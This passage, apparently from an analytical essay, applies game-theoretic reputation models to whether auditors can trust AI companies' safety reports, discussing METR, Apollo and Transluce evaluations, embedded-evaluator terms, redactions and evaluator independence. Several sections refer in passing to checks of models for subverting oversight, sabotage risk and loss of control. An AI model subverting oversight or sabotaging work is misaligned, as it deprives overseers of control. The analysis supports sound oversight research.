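The models assume that outsiders never see a change of type, but some changes at AI companies are public. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk.

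By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports.

On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated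 with it.

An auditor could draw two kinds of conclusion from such events. One is that the company may have changed. Suppose an auditor is 90% sure that a company is honest when the head of its safety reporting leaves. The auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that the departure has changed how the company reports, and would give a changed company a 10% chance of being honest. Its estimate that the company is honest falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, even though no report has turned out to be false.

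The other possibility is that the event reveals what the company was like all along. If OpenAI's account is right, an honest company might have dismissed the three researchers too, so the dismissals are weak evidence about whether its reports are honest. If the researchers are right, the dismissals are evidence that the company doesn't want outsiders to learn too much. An auditor that thought such dismissals twice as likely at a dishonest company as at an honest one would lower the company's reputation from 50% to 33%. But nobody has a record of similar cases from which to estimate that ratio, and neither a resignation nor a dismissal shows whether any particular report was true.

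A company also has some control over who leaves, whereas replacement in the models is random. If it dismisses the people most likely to object to a misleading report, it becomes less honest. Voluntary departures may have the same effect. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Those who followed his advice could speak more freely, but the auditor would have less reason to trust reports from the colleagues who stayed.

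### Honest but mistaken

A company can also be honest but wrong about its own models. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold, for instance, doesn't mean that either was dishonest. An auditor deciding whether to rely on a clear report needs to know how good the company's tests are as well as whether it reports the results honestly.

Suppose two companies report every test result truthfully. At the first, 94% of models are safe and the tests never err. At the second, only 40% are safe, and the tests pass every safe model but miss nine in ten dangerous ones. Both file clear reports for 94 models in 100. An auditor that compares the reports with the test logs will find both companies honest and can never tell them apart. But a model with a clear report from the second company has only a 43% chance of being safe. If the auditor wants to be 90% sure that a model is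 safe before approving it, it must be about 83% sure that the model comes from the first company, and honest reports cannot raise its confidence to that level.

*Reputation Effects under Interdependent Values* (Pei, 2020) shows that a record of good conduct can count against the player. In one of the paper's examples, customers gain by buying from a high-quality firm that makes an effort, but lose by buying from a low-quality firm even if it makes the same effort. They can see how much effort the firm has made in the past, but not how earlier purchases turned out. If they think low-quality firms are the most likely to keep making an effort, they will take steady effort as a sign of low quality. The firm then has to give up either its reputation for effort or its chance of looking high-quality.

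Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee can then fail. Pei proves that if the best response to a commitment type's action depends on a lasting hidden fact of this kind, and commitment types are rare enough, then for some payoffs of the long-lived player there is an equilibrium in which even a very patient player earns less than its commitment payoff. For other payoffs, such as in a version of the example where effort costs high-quality firms less, the guarantee still holds as long as customers start out thinking that high quality is more likely than not.

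Among AI developers, the company with better tests may instead lose more approvals by reporting honestly. In our reporting game, an honest company whose tests catch every dangerous model has to make 60 admissions per 100 models. An honest company with similar models, whose tests catch only one dangerous model in ten, makes six. An auditor might therefore reasonably suspect that a company that always reports honestly has tests that seldom find anything.

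Pei notes that the failure depends on later players not seeing how earlier ones fared. An auditor that finds out which approved models were dangerous can learn about the tests directly.

A company can also benefit from some lasting doubt about its competence. In another model that Mailath and Samuelson describe, a firm is either competent or inept, and only a competent firm can improve its products by making a burdensome effort. Once customers are almost certain that the firm is competent, one bad product hardly changes their minds, so the firm has little reason to keep trying. Customers foresee this, so they don't trust the firm even at the start, at least in the equilibria considered, where behaviour depends only on the firm's current reputation. If an inept firm might replace the competent one at any time, customers never become that certain, and there is an equilibrium in which the competent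 firm always makes an effort, provided the effort isn't too burdensome. By the same logic, an AI company with an excellent testing record will have more reason to keep testing carefully if auditors worry that its best testers might leave.

*Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) adds that too much replacement is just as harmful. If the firm's type is redrawn every round, its past doesn't help predict its future, so it never makes an effort.

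### When the wish to look honest makes reports worse

In the cases discussed so far, a developer that wants a good reputation has to behave more like an honest one. In *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003), the wish to look good instead destroys all the value of the relationship. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) explains this example and identifies when the same thing happens elsewhere.

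A car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Suppose the motorist gets a payoff of 1 from the right repair and −2 from the wrong one. A good mechanic has the same interests as the motorist, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Each motorist comes once and sees which repairs the mechanic has done before, but not whether they were needed. If everyone knew the mechanic was good, motorists would always hire him and he would always do the right repair.

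Suppose motorists think there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is bad. A good mechanic who works honestly replaces half the engines, so each replacement doubles the odds that he is bad. Motorists stop hiring him when the probability passes two thirds, which takes eight replacements in a row. After seven, a good mechanic whose next car needs an engine has a strong reason to do a tune-up instead, because that would prove he isn't bad. But motorists won't hire him if they expect a tune-up whatever is wrong with the car. Seven replacements are therefore enough to end his career, so he has the same reason to do the wrong repair after six, and so on back to the first.

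With these payoffs, the mechanic is never hired once his patience is above 0.75, assuming motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good. Without that assumption, he may sometimes find work, but his payoff still approaches zero as he becomes more patient. Imitating an honest commitment type doesn't prevent this because, as in the purchase game, motorists who don't hire him learn nothing more about him.

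The equivalent in AI would be a developer that wants the auditor to make the right decision about every model, facing an auditor that suspects it of reporting every model as safe. After a run of safe models, its truthful reports look the same as those of a developer that never admits danger. It might then report a safe model as dangerous to show that it will admit danger. Once the auditor expects this, a report of danger no longer means that the model is dangerous, and the auditor may start to ignore the developer's reports.

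Wolitzky describes a shorter version by Stephen Morris, in which an adviser gives advice twice. The adviser either shares the listener's aims or always wants the same decision. If both types care much more about the second occasion, the first advice is worthless, because each would say whatever improved their reputation. A well-meaning developer with a crucial release ahead might similarly be tempted to look strict about a minor model.

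Ely and colleagues set out several conditions that this kind of failure requires. The listener must be free to walk away and must learn nothing more after leaving. Every action that would persuade the listener to stay must sometimes look like the bad type's behaviour, and the player must have some other action that looks less suspicious. The honest commitment type must not be too likely compared with the bad one. With the payoffs above, motorists would always hire a mechanic with more than a one in three chance of being committed to honest work. But when both commitment types are very unlikely, the honest one must be many times more likely than the bad one to rule out the problem.

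The reporting game doesn't meet these conditions as it stands. A distrusted developer keeps filing reports, so the auditor can still learn from its admissions. Perfect checks would also remove the problem, since a long run of clear reports that all proved true wouldn't harm an honest developer. Imperfect checks might not. Ely and colleagues find that even when motorists can see whether repaired cars work, the mechanic still fails if the correct repair sometimes doesn't fix the car. The risk is greatest when checks are unreliable and an auditor that loses trust in the developer stops collecting reports.

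It also requires a developer that cares more about accurate decisions than about approval. AI companies have tended to choose favourable tests and conditions for their own models, which suggests unwarranted clear reports are the greater danger. The mechanic's problem may apply more to outside testers. A tester that has truthfully confirmed ten clear reports in a row might worry about seeming too close to the companies and be tempted to find fault with the eleventh.

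The losses can be avoided even when the conditions hold. Ely and colleagues show that the mechanic can rescue his reputation if he can visibly give customers enough money to make hiring him worthwhile whatever repair he does. Similarly, a developer might pay for tests it doesn't control, so that the auditor gains from the arrangement even if it ignores the developer's own reports. Ely and Välimäki also show that the losses can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives. Unlike a motorist who needs one repair, a regulator that will deal with the same company for years has a reason to keep listening after a suspicious run of reports, because what it learns will help it later.

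## Whether audits of frontier labs repeat as the model requires

Fudenberg and Levine's basic theorem assumes that the auditor cares only about the current report, so it doesn't fit a regulator that expects to deal with the same company for years. The theorem also requires many rounds that are similar enough for the auditor to learn from one about the next. The developer must expect the later rounds to happen and value them enough to wait for them, and it must not control what the checks find.

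### How often anyone checks a leading lab

METR dates its evaluations, so they can be roughly counted by year. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists five evaluations from 2025 that covered OpenAI models and one from 2026, of GPT-5.6 Sol. For Anthropic, it lists two from 2025 and one from 2026. METR also reviews companies' own safety work, such as the methods behind OpenAI's gpt-oss models in October 2025. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and it reviewed two broader Anthropic risk reports in May and November. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together.

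METR examined OpenAI's models or methods about six times in 2025 and twice in 2026 before its embedded work there. It examined Anthropic's about three times in 2025 and six times in 2026. Other evaluators add to these counts, but much of their work measures what a model can do rather than testing whether the company's published conclusion was true. The three reviews of Anthropic's reports in 2026 come closest to the checks in the theorem. So a leading lab might get three such checks a year, or six on a generous count.

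The number of checks also affects patience, because δ compares one round with the next and a developer cares less about the next round if it is further away. Suppose a company values a dollar of profit next year at 80 cents today. The table applies this to the reporting game, with a 1% prior on the honest type and the most distrustful auditor that the theorem allows.

| Checked reports a year | δ | Share of honest payoff guaranteed (auditor wants 50% confidence) | Average wait for trust (auditor wants 50% confidence) | Average wait for trust (auditor wants 90% confidence) |
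|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 25% | 7 years | 98 years |
| 3 | 0.93 | 62% | 2 years | 33 years |
| 6 | 0.96 | 78% | 1 year | 16 years |

The figures in the last column are much worse because a cautious auditor distrusts clear reports even if it expects the developer to falsely clear only 8% of dangerous models. It may then already expect the developer to admit the danger in the other 92%, so an admission hardly surprises it and can raise the developer's reputation by as little as a factor of 1.08. The developer may need 59 admissions instead of four. Even at six checks a year, it is then guaranteed only about 3% of the honest payoff. The 16-year wait is longer than OpenAI's 11-year history.

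These are worst cases, but a reputation may take longest to build with the auditors who have the most reason for caution, such as those judging weapons risks.

### Whether the rounds are alike

In the reporting game, each model is drawn independently of the last, so any of them may test the developer's honesty. Real models, however, mostly become more capable over time. Once a company has admitted that one model can help a novice make a known weapon, everyone expects it to say the same about the next, so repeating the admission is weak evidence of honesty. Reports are informative when a model might be the first to cross a threshold, and a company's safety framework has only a handful of thresholds.

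The rounds don't have to be identical, because the developer's type connects them. If the same people and rules govern all of a company's reports, its honesty about biology test results is evidence about its honesty on hacking tests. But if different teams write the reports, the auditor may have to build trust in each team separately.

The checks change too. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the model or the software around it. One remedy is to keep the claims fixed while the models change. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators verify or falsify developers' safety claims. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, is now examining four such claims at OpenAI, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert oversight.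 If OpenAI made the same four claims about every major model, an auditor could compare the results over the years.

Growth in the industry partly makes up for the small number of rounds. If each approval is worth 5% more than the one before, a developer with a δ of 0.9 behaves as if its δ were 0.945, and its guarantee rises from 51% of the honest payoff to 69%. This requires steady growth, because a single release worth far more than anything after it would give the developer a good reason to lie at that point, as Ettinger and Jehiel's senders did in the fifth period.

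### If the game ends before trust arrives

Daniel Luo's *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* studies games in which the players' actions affect the chance that the game ends. The long-lived player gives every round equal weight, so it is as patient as possible, but it earns nothing after the game ends. A 10% risk of ending in each round therefore has much the same effect as a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, and extra patience can't offset that risk.

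Suppose that each round in which the auditor distrusts a developer brings a 10% chance that the developer goes out of business. In the worst case for the 50% auditor, the developer has about a 51% chance of surviving until its fourth admission. A very patient developer's guaranteed payoff, which would otherwise approach the full honest payoff, is then only about half that amount. With a 30% risk per round, it is 12% of the full honest payoff.

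The risk of exit can also make honesty a bad choice for a developer that the auditor already trusts. Take the simple repeated game in which the auditor believes the developer until its first false clear, and add a chance x that each admission ends the game, perhaps because a rival takes the market while the developer holds its model back. Honesty is then worthwhile only if

δ ≥ 1/(1.4 − x).

Without this risk, the threshold is 0.71, as before. It rises to 0.77 if x is 10% and to 0.91 if x is 30%. If x is 40% or more, no developer is patient enough.

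Luo finds two conditions that restore the full commitment payoff when opponents can see every past action of the long-lived player. The first, like the inequality above, requires the future to be valuable enough, after allowing for exit, to make the commitment action worth taking. The second, which economists call a *Markov* condition, requires opponents with the same beliefs about the player's type to always act the same way. When both conditions hold, a strategic player takes the commitment action and its opponents respond as if it were committed, starting from the first round.

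A great deal depends on the Markov condition. In Luo's version of the chain-store game, the monopolist earns 2 in each round it survives if a rival stays out, 1 if it shares the market and 0 if it fights. Suppose it has a 99% chance of surviving a round without entry, but only a 1% chance of surviving one in which a rival enters, whether it shares or fights. If rivals always stayed out, it would earn 198 in total on average.

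There is nevertheless an equilibrium in which the monopolist earns about 2. The first rival enters, expecting the monopolist to share, and it does. This reveals that the monopolist isn't the type that always fights, but later rivals stay out anyway because they expect it to fight from then on. Fighting the first rival would also have kept later ones out, but would have earned slightly less in that round, so the monopolist shares and the game usually ends at once. The Markov condition rules out this equilibrium because once rivals know the monopolist's type, they must treat it as they would in a game with no reputation at stake, which makes revealing its type much less attractive.

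An AI regulator could come closer to the Markov condition by publishing how a developer's record will affect its next approval. The regulator would then have to treat two developers with the same record the same way.

Nobody knows whether AI development will have an ending of this kind, but a race could produce one if one company's lead became decisive, because later approvals might then not matter. A small, constant chance of this in each round would only lower every developer's δ. But a developer that could see the decisive release coming would have no reputational reason to report it honestly, and its honesty might weaken over the releases just before it, as the borrowers' did near the end of the lending game.

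A catastrophe caused by a dangerous model could also end the game. If it would also ruin the developer, the developer has a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on anyone's trust. But if the developer already expects to lose all future approvals after a false clear, the possibility of disaster adds to the deterrent only through liability or the developer's own concern about the harm. The auditor would also discover the false report too late to use the information.

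### An auditor that plans ahead

The theorem's short-sighted auditor approves a model as soon as it thinks a clear report is reliable enough, but a long-lived auditor might not. In *Reputation in perturbed repeated games*, Martin Cripps, Klaus Schmidt and Jonathan Thomas find that a player who may be a commitment type still has a guaranteed minimum payoff against a long-lived opponent, though generally a lower one than in Fudenberg and Levine's result. It is lower because the player can rely only on the opponent not to accept less overall than the opponent could secure by itself, rather than on the opponent choosing what is best for itself in the current round.

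In the reporting game, the auditor can guarantee itself a score of 60% by rejecting every model, even when the developer is perfectly honest. The developer has private information in this game, unlike in the games the theorem covers, but the same reasoning would not guarantee an honest developer any payoff.

An auditor might behave this way if it suspected that the developer was honest only because nobody trusted it yet, and would file worthless reports forever once somebody did. Suppose the auditor could avoid this danger by waiting one more round. Trusting an honest developer raises the auditor's score by 0.4 a round, so waiting gives up 0.4 now but protects a gain of 0.4 in every later round. If the auditor's own patience is 0.95, it prefers to wait whenever it sees more than about a 5% chance of the bad outcome. The developer can't disprove the suspicion while it is distrusted, because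 the auditor expects honest reports before the first approval either way.

In 1996 Marco Celentani, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that noise can solve this problem. If the player sees its opponent's actions imperfectly, and any action could produce any observation, the player will sometimes react as if the opponent had trusted it. The opponent gradually learns how the player responds to trust without deliberately taking the risk. A sufficiently patient player can then again secure nearly its commitment payoff, and sometimes more, because it can also build a reputation for rules that reward or punish the opponent. The AI equivalent might be to approve a few low-stakes releases early and watch whether the reports stay accurate.

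Both results concern a player much more patient than its opponent. A company under pressure from investors may well be less patient than a government regulator, so neither result gives the company much assurance.

Planning ahead can help the auditor. If a developer falsely reports 65% of its dangerous models as safe, an auditor that follows its reports is right about 61 models in 100, while one that rejects every model is right about 60. A short-sighted auditor follows the reports to gain that one correct decision. A long-lived auditor could instead reject every model reported safe until the developer's record improved. If the developer then reported honestly, the auditor would make 39 more correct decisions per 100 models than by following the current reports.

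The developer has to believe that the auditor will hold out. An auditor that deals with many companies over many years could build a reputation for this, with the roles in the theorem reversed. A regulator under political pressure to allow the release of popular models would find this harder, since rejecting the 40 safe ones has downsides that the simple scoring leaves out.

### What the companies let evaluators see and publish

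In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team was receiving employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work itself, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

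A developer's redactions can be extensive. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

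OpenAI announced its programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The programme covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge.

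Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot that gives Transluce staff six weeks of access to selected safety tests and a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It sees the report before publication and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but it can say publicly which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

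Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This right matters more after October's dispute over whether OpenAI had dismissed a researcher for how he communicated with METR.

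### How steering a check affects reputation

The greatest danger to reputation is a developer choosing which of its reports outsiders can check. A dishonest developer would open only its true reports, so every check would confirm them and its record would look the same as an honest developer's. OpenAI has some of this power because it sets the scope of each assessment. It says METR will set its own priorities within one selected training run, which limits this power but does not remove it. Transluce's right to list refused requests also helps, because it makes refusals part of the record.

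Suppressing the result of a check does less damage if the auditor knows it was suppressed. Suppose a developer's reputation is the chance the auditor gives that it is the honest type, which starts at 30%. The auditor expects a strategic developer to file false clears for half of its dangerous models. An exposed false clear would reduce the developer's reputation to zero. Now suppose an honest developer suppresses the results of checks on half of its reports to protect trade secrets, while a strategic one suppresses half of the checks on its true reports and every check that would expose a false one. If the auditor sees that the check of a clear report was suppressed, it lowers the developer's reputation only to 15%, because an honest developer might have suppressed the result too.

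Anthropic's arrangement is better than this because METR can publish its verdict even when it can't publish the evidence. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement, since they can't follow the argument themselves.

Delay is a separate problem. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication, which makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit. But if the result of a check comes out one release late, a developer that has lied once can lie again before anyone reacts. The patience needed to keep it honest in the simple repeated game then rises from 0.71 to 0.82, or to 0.87 with a delay of two releases. Delays of this length already occur without developers having any right to request them. METR's November review of Anthropic covered models from July, and METR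 had evaluated another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, in September.

Reviewers can also change the report they are checking. METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and then an updated version. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the updated review anticipated. Such revisions are good for safety and give readers a better report. But if a developer's reports are always corrected before the final verdict, its record will be better than its first drafts justify. METR avoided this by keeping its original review public and explaining how the two versions differed.

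Some of the most important problems may arise before there is a public report to check. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models couldn't have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators can examine those earlier stages, but under Transluce's terms, only OpenAI and its board's committee will learn what they find about internal-only models. The public therefore can't use those findings to judge OpenAI's next report.

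### Who checks the evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets the conditions under which an evaluation counts as independent. It bars the company under evaluation from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest. According to Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, AEF-1 also requires evaluators to have a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

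*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard has many loopholes. The standard's checklist covers only whether evaluators work for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so it misses people who have just left, recent consultants and people with a job offer. Bak-Coleman points to METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which one evaluator was talking to Anthropic about a job while the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. Scientific journals commonly ask about earlier interests as well, and *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months.

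He also notes that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership stake but doesn't expressly forbid control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and none of his examples shows that a conflict changed a result. He learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosure, which went beyond what the checklist asked for.

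After his first post on the subject, people involved in the forum pointed him to AEF-1, which prompted this second post. OpenAI's terms for its pilot address part of his complaint by including conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors.

The most important criticism for reputation is that an evaluator who depends on a company's invitation has a reason to avoid displeasing it, because the company controls future access. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and Transluce accepts none for the OpenAI pilot, so neither has quite the same conflict of interest as the audit firms in Gujarat, whose clients paid them. But both need access to do their work, and a company can withdraw access as easily as a fee.

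Evaluators also have reputations to protect, and they can build them faster than the companies can. METR lists at least 15 model evaluations since March 2023, across several developers. The theorem could apply to METR as the sender, with the public as its auditor, but only if someone checks whether METR's verdicts were right. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation.

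### Checks that require less trust

Another approach is to design checks that neither side can steer. Google DeepMind described one in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), which explains that usually either the evaluator has to show the developer its test questions or the developer has to hand over the model. In the pilot, the questions and the model went into a secure computing environment instead. Google couldn't see the questions, the evaluators couldn't see the model's internal parameters, and each side could verify this using cryptographic evidence.

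According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing institute AVERI and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased questions. The pilot shows that the method works, but it does not yet check the most capable systems, because Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models.

The method removes one kind of developer control, because a company can't train a model on questions it has never seen. It also makes rounds more comparable, since an evaluator can ask next year's model the same secret questions. It doesn't make checks more frequent or give the developer a longer future to care about. Secrecy alone also doesn't show that the harness brings out the model's full ability, or that the model in the secure environment is the one customers will get, which was the problem with Llama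 4.

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much they rely on the company's word. The paper recommends the first level, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI. It recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors get more non-public information and examine the company as a whole, including its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. This would make checks harder to steer, particularly since the paper also recommends that auditors choose their own measures and that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

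The paper addresses the shortage of rounds by calling for continuous monitoring, which combines periodic deep audits, reviews after a major release or incident, and automated checks of things that change quickly. A hundred automated checks of one model would mostly confirm the same facts, so they wouldn't be a hundred independent tests of the developer's honesty. But they would shorten the time in which the developer could profit from being wrongly cleared.

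At the fourth level, auditors could rule out any materially significant deception by the company. If they could do this before release, they wouldn't need to know the developer's type, and the developer wouldn't need a reputation to be believed. According to the paper, neither the third level nor the fourth is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and the leading companies should start piloting the methods both would require.
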